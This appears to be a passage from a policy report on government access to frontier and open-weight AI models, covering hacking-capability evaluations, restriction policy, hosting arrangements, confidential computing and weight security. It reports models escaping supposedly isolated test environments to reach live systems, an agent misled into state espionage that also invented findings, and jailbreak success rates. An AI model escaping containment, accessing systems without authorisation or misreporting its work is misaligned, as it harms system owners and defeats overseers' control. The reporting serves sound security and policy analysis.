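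Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A ministry's own files are more like a private test, so the larger figure may be the better guide to how open models would perform on them. The gap is also wider for hacking than for general work.

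Grogan's claim in March that open models had already reached frontier performance goes too far. In July, Moonshot AI acknowledged in *Kimi K3* that its model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Raschka's measure also leaves out the developers' unreleased models, which matter to a state worried about what its rivals might have, but less to a ministry choosing a tool, since it couldn't buy them.

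### Dependence on Chinese developers

The strongest weights a government can legally hold come from a Chinese company. Running the model domestically keeps the government's data away from Beijing, but it doesn't change what the developer put into the weights. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, criticises Chinese open models for having weaker safeguards. A model's failure to refuse harmful requests is a fairly small problem inside a ministry, since few civil servants will ask it how to make illegal drugs. A model that follows instructions hidden in a document, or writes subtly insecure code, is much more worrying, and a government would have to test for that itself. Moonshot also warns that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, which is a reason to limit what it can do on an official network.

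Washington may also object. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that the US was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 technology founders and companies protested in a letter to the administration. It accepted tougher rules for services operated by companies in an adversary's jurisdiction, but asked officials not to restrict firms that run published weights on their own machines. That distinction would also suit an allied government that runs the weights itself. Even so, an ally that builds its public services on Kimi could find it harder to negotiate access to Mythos. The UAE has already had to accept limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology.

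Kimi K3's licence lets a ministry run the model for itself, but a company with annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling the model as a service. A government that wants its national telecoms company to host Kimi for hospitals and town halls may therefore need Moonshot's permission.

The supply of new open models could also stop. Developers publish weights because it serves their interests, and they can stop at any time. Beijing could also stop Chinese developers from publishing, though its draft export controls exempt technology that is already public. CNAS found Chinese models in the national projects of six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan. None of those governments has any say in what Alibaba or Moonshot publishes next, and governments that build on Llama, still the most common base, have no say in what Meta publishes.

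A local copy falls behind without new releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka's measure put it 64 days behind the frontier, and a month later it was 93 days behind. That count rises by one each day, so it measures the model's age, not how much ability the user is missing. A two-year-old model may be adequate for translation or summarising, but a security team facing attackers with newer models would notice the difference much sooner.

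### Keeping copies and sharing machines

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights in the country, with enough machines to run them, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. According to CEPS, the main sites for open models, GitHub and Hugging Face, depend on American infrastructure. An order to those sites could make new copies harder to get, but it would not affect copies a government already has. As an example of how hard published weights are to suppress, CEPS cites Italy's ban on DeepSeek's app in January 2025, which left the weights free to download.

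Storage is cheap enough that a state could keep every strong open model, including those it has no plans to use. It would also need to keep the software that runs them. When Kimi K3 came out, vLLM could run it only with specially prepared packages, because the model relied on unfinished versions of other programs. A government that saved only the weights might spend the first weeks of a crisis trying to make them work. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise regular practice in switching critical work from the hosted model to the local one. This would show which tasks the weaker model can't do while there is still time to make other arrangements.

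The machines are the expensive part, and states can share them. Much of the difference between 420 and 9,000 users in the sizing figures above comes from newer hardware and expert tuning, which a group of small countries could afford more easily together. They could also hire one good operations team rather than each struggling to run its own. The EU already shares supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme, and in 2026 India and the UAE established a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws on both countries' experience to argue that complete independence is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the US or China.

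Sharing a cluster brings back some of the original problem for the country that doesn't host it, because the host could keep the machines for itself in an emergency. If a cyberattack hit Estonia and Finland on the same day, both would want the whole cluster. The partners would need to agree in advance on a reserved share for each member, and each could keep its own copy of the weights and a small installation at home for its most critical work.

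## How much security does restricting access buy?

Criminals and hostile governments can download the same open models that a state can run for itself. This limits the protection gained by restricting closed models, and the four positions differ on how much remains. Developers and the US government justify their control by the harm that the wrong users could do. Dependent states lose time while they wait for approval. Supporters of sovereign inference rely on developers who publish weights, and restricting a closed model stops working once someone publishes a comparable open one.

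A restriction can only delay attackers, so defenders have to use that time to close the flaws the model finds. For any single flaw, the condition is:

*time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < delay before attackers have a comparable model*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders get a model on day 0 and attackers get an equally good one on day 180. The defenders find 1,000 serious flaws in the first 30 days. Their engineers then fix four a day, and each fix takes another 30 days to reach users. A fix must be ready by day 150 to arrive in time, so the engineers have 120 days and fix 480 flaws. The other 520 are still open when the attackers start looking. If the model leaks to attackers on day 90, the engineers fix only 120 in time. To fix 960, the defenders would need either a 300-day delay or engineers who could fix eight flaws a day.

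### The case against restricting

On 14 June, two days after the US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it. They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Signatories who run security companies had a business interest in the models, but the objection was sound. The order took both models, including the public version, Fable 5, from defenders as well as attackers, so it gave neither side a head start.

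A second objection is that restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, which was the concern behind David Sacks's warning in July. The group of 179 technology founders and companies made a related plea on behalf of firms that run models with published weights.

Some critics thought the restriction had already failed. Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep the technology from malicious users. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that the alliance's leaders thought a dramatic acceleration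 was only months away.

Lambert (2026) makes the bolder claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert expected more incidents but no sudden breakdown. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai with similar hacking skills, had been out for over a month without much visible damage.

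The "Black October" wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period of repair ahead. Defenders disclose flaws so that people can fix them, so a surge in disclosures may show that defenders are working faster, that attackers are, or both.

### The case for restricting

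In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI argues for delay because, while the best hacking models are closed, defenders with access to them have "preparation time" before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Since nobody can recall published weights, restricting first is also the safer choice when a model's dangers are uncertain.

The argument assumes that the closed models can do something new. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is the best public evidence that Mythos Preview can. AISI gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

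The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. Starting from a foothold, an attacker must take 32 steps to control the whole network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts and AISI's industrial simulation in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

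The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, and left open whether it could break into well-defended ones.

Anthropic lost this lead within a month, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same network in two of ten attempts. But the defenders' head start depends much more on when attackers get a model that nobody controls. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users and block their requests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) was therefore premature in concluding that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

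### The tests of Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), used ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench tests models only on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack it reaches, and the last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker run any program on the target.

| | GLM-5.2 (open, June) | Kimi K3 (open, July) | Best closed models |
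|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above 32% |
| Arbitrary code execution, of 41 flaws | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network completed, of 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, although its one complete run would have set a record in March. The testers called the results preliminary because they ran only a few tests and based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

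The closed models were tested without their external safeguards, so their scores reflect the capabilities that a vetted partner or someone who stole the models might have. An ordinary criminal can use only the public versions of those models, which block much of this work. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may already have been the better tool for that criminal. If so, the safeguards on closed models were working, and the best open model largely determined what unsophisticated attackers could do.

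Open models are also cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker with many poorly defended targets could afford dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### How long the delay lasts

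Researchers usually measure the delay by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on the simulated networks. The longer figure came from the networks, which AISI considered weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. CAISI (2026) separately found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

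Two later estimates are similar. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones.

| Tester and date | Open model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
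|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (August) | The best of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 5 months |

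These gaps are longer than the three months Raschka calculated for general ability, so closed models still have a larger lead in hacking. But even if the gap stays the same, attackers' tools improve as fast as the frontier does. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

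For Mythos Preview itself, the delay was probably a little under five months. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically for this work and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai thus accepted the case for giving defenders a head start, but two weeks is only enough for the quickest repairs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep their registration requirements permanently.

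After testing GLM-5.3, Anthropic announced that the models it had been preparing for "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple methods defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in those tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from alarm about open models, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

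Epoch AI's estimate and a test by the security firm Irregular are both less alarming. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. In Irregular's test, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the firm's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. Z.ai's special training may explain the difference, because a model that has practised building exploits can do very well at that and less well at the rest of an attack.

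In June, Anthropic forecast that an open model would come close to Mythos Preview in six to twelve months, but the first arrived in less than three. By 10 September, when the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed on 4 November. By AISI's figures, restricting Mythos 5 gave its first partners a lead of about five months over users of open models, but gave ENISA only about two.

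### Leaks

Restricting access to the newest model does not limit the use of models already on sale. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its commercial coding agent to spy on about thirty technology, finance, chemical and government organisations. The company attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence and disclosed it in November. The operators had misled the model about the purpose of the work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, while humans stepped in at a few decision points.

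Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on a service it could monitor, which is an argument for hosted access. But the monitoring didn't prevent the first break-ins.

Attackers can also get the same result from a different model. Anthropic said that other models could reproduce the exploit that had led to the June order. If so, the order did very little to keep that exploit from anyone who wanted it.

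Even a model that no customer can use may escape containment. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the company for isolating the models poorly and reject the popular claim that they had "gone rogue". Any agency that receives a model with reduced safeguards would have to isolate it better than OpenAI did.

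The delay also depends on the attacker. A large state may have its own strong model or be able to steal one, so an American restriction may not delay it. A criminal gang usually has to wait for an open model or find a way past a closed one's safeguards. Restrictions therefore probably protect hospitals and town halls from ransomware better than they protect foreign ministries from espionage.

### Whether defenders used the time

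Mozilla made good use of its head start. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports.

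Elsewhere the evidence is much weaker. Anthropic knew of patches for only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects by late May, and its partners have published very little about their own fixes. In September, Fasano and colleagues cited the flaws found through Project Glasswing as evidence of the head start, but those flaws still have to be fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect models are already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

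Installing the fix becomes more urgent once attackers have a capable model, because the fix shows them where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so a correction can appear there before users receive the update. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such corrections and got working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. If a user visited a malicious page, the attacker could copy files from their computer. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to set up such a page and get people to visit it.

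Firefox, which has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), normally updates itself. But a hospital scanner or power station controller may wait months for a maintenance window, during which anyone with an open model can study the fix. In the invented example, a 180-day delay would not protect a product whose updates took six months to install, however quickly its engineers worked.

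Many attacks don't need a new flaw. The AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that attacks by current models are noisy and fairly easy to detect. A ministry that hasn't installed last year's updates will gain more from installing them than from any restriction on Mythos, and it doesn't need permission from Anthropic or Washington to do so.

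### What would settle the question

The tests so far measure the right-hand side of the inequality fairly well, but nobody has published comparable data for the left-hand side. For each serious flaw found with a restricted model, researchers would need to know when it was discovered, when it was fixed and when most users had installed the fix. They would also need the first date on which an open model could find or exploit the same flaw. The share of flaws closed before that date would show how much of the delay defenders had used.

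Researchers could do much of this now. They could run GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the April versions of software that Glasswing partners have since repaired, and count how many of the same flaws the models find. The partners could wait until the fixes were widely installed, then supply the other dates without revealing technical details. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, already collects reports of this kind and would be a natural place to assemble them.

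Researchers would also need a comparison group, since some of the flaws would have been fixed anyway. They could use software of similar size and importance whose makers got no early access, though the comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose partners that were already good at security. If both groups had fixed about the same share of their flaws by the end of August, early access added little. If the partners had fixed a much larger share, that would strengthen the case for restricting the next model and for giving more defenders access on the first day.

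## Can sensitive public work run safely on a private company's model?

A tax office that asks a hosted model to check a return has to send the return to whoever runs the model. Sending data this way could expose citizens' records or, for other public bodies, military plans. A public body could avoid this by running a copy of the model on its own machines, but the developer would then risk losing control of the model's weights, its most valuable file.

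### How protecting one side exposes the other

Suppose a counter-espionage unit spends a month asking a model about the travel, debts and contacts of forty people. A foreign spy with a stolen login might send very similar requests. To catch the spy, the provider needs to keep the requests and sometimes have its staff read them, but the unit can't let outsiders see its list of suspects. If the provider keeps nothing, the unit's secrets are safer but the spy is harder to catch.

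Anthropic has announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Fewer people would see the requests because software would do the checking. But an alert still reveals something about the request that triggered it, and someone has to investigate the false alarms.

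Updates cause a similar conflict. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer wants to install a fix immediately, and needs a connection to the machines that run the model to do so. But the developer could also use that connection to enter the customer's network, as could a government that can give the developer orders or anyone who has broken into the developer's systems. If a ministry closes the connection, its model misses these fixes while its weaknesses become more widely known.

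A state may also want to examine the weights for hidden behaviour, while the developer would prefer to seal them so that nobody on site can copy them. Developers have reason to be careful, because after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

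### Four hosting arrangements

The table compares four ways of hosting a closed model for a public body. It describes typical arrangements, and a contract can change some entries.

| Arrangement | Who can read requests | Who updates the model | Who can switch it off | Whose law reaches the data | Lag behind the newest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service under contract | The provider, for as long as it keeps them | The provider | The provider or its government | The provider's home country and the country where the servers are | None |
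| Government-authorised cloud | Approved provider staff, under audited rules | The provider, under audited change controls | The provider or its government | The same as for a commercial service | Weeks |
| Cloud run by a domestic operator | The operator, and the developer if it does the monitoring | The operator installs what the developer supplies | The operator, or the developer by ending the licence | Domestic law, plus foreign law if a foreign company controls the data | Depends on when the developer supplies the new model |
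| Isolated copy on a classified or disconnected network | The agency and its security-cleared contractors | The agency installs what the developer delivers | The agency | The agency's own state | Grows until the next delivery |

A good commercial contract can forbid the provider from training on the customer's data, shorten how long it keeps requests and specify which country the servers are in. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a valid warrant or similar order, demand data that an American company controls, even if the servers are in another country. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French public data would never reach American authorities without French consent.

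A domestic operator is meant to solve this problem. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for the German public sector planned for launch in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run OpenAI's models in German data centres, with a planned 4,000 AI chips. German staff would operate the service under German law, which would make an American demand for the data much harder to enforce. But Delos uses Microsoft's Azure technology, and the models are OpenAI's. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could stop OpenAI from supplying the next model. Delos could keep running the current one only if it held the weights and could start the software without OpenAI's permission. A German ministry should find out in writing whether both are true before it signs.

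The isolated copy gives the agency the most privacy. Anthropic's models first reached American secret networks in November 2024, through the contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud. More recently, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and it found vulnerabilities in them, according to an unnamed official cited in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story from June 2026. The Next Web (2026) cautions that this shows how fast the model works in an exercise and is not evidence that anyone had broken into those systems.

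The same article, from 24 June, reports that the National Security Agency was authorised to keep using Mythos on classified networks. By then, other customers had lost Mythos 5. The order came from the NSA's own government, so the agency's continued access is not evidence that isolation protected it. A foreign intelligence service would probably need an American export licence to get a copy for its own classified networks.

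An agency with an isolated copy also takes over the developer's duties. It has to watch for misuse by its staff, install updates by hand and make sure the network is isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cybersecurity safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. An agency that receives Mythos with its safeguards off should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the environment before starting the model.

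An authorised cloud or a domestic operator is probably safe enough for drafting, translation and most casework, provided the office can manage without the model for a while. Military plans and the names of informants belong on an isolated network, even if the model there is several months old. The difficult cases fall between these two groups. A national tax database, for example, is too sensitive for an ordinary contract, but thousands of officials must use it every day.

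### What FedRAMP authorisation checks

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work on 4 August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has FedRAMP authorisation, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). OpenAI had first released the models to a small group of partners 39 days earlier, so federal agencies were at most a few weeks behind the public.

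The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. The provider first defines which machines, software and staff belong to the service. It then shows how it meets security controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, which cover areas such as logins, encryption, activity logs, patching, backups and the response to a break-in. An independent assessor tests the controls. The traditional rules require 156 controls if a breach would do limited harm, 323 if the harm would be serious and 410 if it would be severe. After authorisation, the provider must keep scanning for flaws and reporting what it finds. A faster route called FedRAMP 20x, introduced in 2025, relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents.

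FedRAMP assesses the service around the model, not whether GPT-5.6 calculates a pension correctly or what it does when an official lets it act on its own. Kelley notes that the models went live weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous digital attack, and nobody could have predicted the attack from an authorisation of ChatGPT Enterprise. The scheme also covers only unclassified information. It gives a foreign ministry useful evidence of a provider's security practices, but doesn't protect it against an American order to stop the service.

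### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit. To work on the data, a computer normally has to decrypt it, and at that point whoever administers the machine can read it in memory. Confidential computing keeps the memory encrypted while the work goes on, in a protected area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Remote attestation lets a customer check from a distance that the protected area is genuine before sending anything to it. For an AI model it works roughly like this:

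1. The host starts the model's software in the protected area. The processor encrypts that area's memory with a key that the host's administrators cannot read.
2. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program.
3. The customer's computer sends a random number, so that the host cannot reply with an old answer.
4. The processor puts the fingerprint, the random number and a newly made public key into a report. It signs the report with a secret key that depends on the chip itself. The AI chips produce a similar report.
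5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
6. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its request with the public key. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.

The developer can use the same check to protect its weights. It keeps them encrypted and releases the key only to a protected area running software it has approved. In principle, a ministry could then host a model it cannot copy, and the developer could supply the model without seeing what the ministry asks. This comes closer than any contract to resolving the conflict between them.

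A successful attestation check shows that a genuine chip in its protected mode is running a particular program, but not that the program is trustworthy. Approved software could send a copy of every request to the developer and still pass the check, so someone the ministry trusts has to read the code. The check also can't detect hidden behaviour in the model's weights or stop the host from switching off the machine.

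The ministry also has to trust the chipmakers, and the main ones (Intel, AMD and Nvidia) are American. Their protections have also failed. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between processor and memory, to extract the secret keys that sign the reports. A host with such a key could forge a report from a protected area that doesn't exist. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest host already has but a criminal abroad would find hard to get. Confidential computing is a good second defence for a data centre that both sides already have some reason to trust.

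### How well developers protect their weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest attack its defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
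| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a developer would need help from national security agencies to do so. Differences in security level also explain why developers hesitate to hand out copies of their models. If a developer at SL4 gives the weights to a ministry at SL2, a thief will target the ministry's copy.

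No leading developer appears to have published an independent audit that places it on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced defences designed to stop sophisticated criminals, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly SL3 with weaker protection against insiders, and Mythos is a much more tempting target than Opus 4 was.

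Fortune (2026) reports that people first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details about it in a publicly accessible database. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly linked to a forum on Discord, a chat platform, gained unauthorised access to the model. One person Fortune interviewed concluded that China must have gained access too, but this was a guess. Using a model without permission is also much less serious than stealing its weights.

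The October intrusion into Anthropic's business systems is more informative. On 26 October Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had got into those systems in under 12 hours. They came in through ordinary software from other companies, which Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, gives the fullest account of what they reached:

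- Cathedral listed salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.
- Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems. Some customers' contact and account details were among the exposed data, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.
- Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights.

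Both companies have a commercial interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells security and is valued at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic sells a service that customers must trust with their secrets. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the other companies' products. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day.

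If Anthropic's account is right, a ministry's requests were safe because the company keeps them apart from its office systems. The contact details still matter, because an attacker who knows which official manages an intelligence agency's account can write that person a very convincing email. FedRAMP would probably not have prevented their exposure, since a provider's sales and personnel software mostly lies outside the service that the assessor examines.

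The weights survived a few hours or days of attack by a small company, a modest test on RAND's scale. That is little evidence that they would survive an attack by insiders or by a state willing to spend a year. Also in October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

### The EU's proposed assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (COM(2026) 502), proposed on 3 June 2026, would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. The table's short descriptions of the requirements follow Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, and the rest comes from the proposal.

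| Level | Main requirement | How the provider proves it | Who would have to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Its own assessment and a public statement | Public bodies whose work does not affect public order |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An independent audit, with a yearly review | Bodies whose work affects public order, if a risk assessment assigns them this level |
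| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | The same | The same |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | The same | The most critical activities, including defence |

A provider at a higher level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it. The provider applies to the authority of the country where it has its head office, and that authority has 60 days to assess the evidence. Other member states then have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any remaining dispute. Customers could claim compensation for losses if a provider broke the rules.

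Each member state would have a year from the law's entry into force to assess its public services, considering how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state read it or the service stopped. The Commission could overrule an assessment it found too lenient. A body that needed a safer service would then have up to 12 months to move, so some ministries might not move until 2029 even if the law took effect in mid-2027. Banks, grid operators and other private firms in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that the Commission could later make this compulsory in some sectors.

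Companies under foreign control could apply for level 3 only if the Commission had approved their home country. To be approved, a country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The Commission published this test nine days before the American order of 12 June. The United States now seems unlikely to pass it.

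But the levels apply to cloud services, and the articles set no separate test for the AI model that runs on them. A French operator might earn level 3 while hosting an American model that its developer could stop updating. The exceptions are also broad. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Three companies from outside the EU hold over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission, so many buyers could make a plausible case for an exception. An agency that wanted Mythos for defensive work would have a particularly strong case, because no European company sells anything comparable.

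### Controls for evaluators and for officials

Most work on secure access to closed models concerns access for outside experts who test them. The framework by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is the most detailed example. It draws on 39 experts and received funding from Google. It doesn't cover access for government regulators or ordinary users, but many of its controls would suit a ministry.

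The framework distinguishes three levels of access. At AL1, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind each word, or permission to retrain it on new data. AL3 gives full access, including the weights. A matrix rates how much each of seven types of access, from sending requests to handling the hardware, contributes to risks such as theft, jailbreaks and stolen logins. Sending requests rates high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, because a model can be distilled from its answers alone. Permission to alter the model's internals is the most dangerous type overall.

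An official with a chatbot account is at AL1. An agency that hosts an isolated copy is much closer to AL3, even if the developer has sealed the weights. The agency would need the strictest controls in the framework, including an environment from which nobody can export files, security screening for staff, and a duty to destroy the data when the contract ends. The framework makes developers responsible for the technical controls on evaluators, but an agency hosting its own copy would have to take over most of them.

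For ordinary officials, the controls on accounts carry over almost unchanged:

- Staff log in with a physical security key as well as a password.
- Each account opens only the tools and files that the job requires.
- Accounts expire automatically, and managers check for forgotten ones when people leave.
- Each side tells the other promptly about a break-in.

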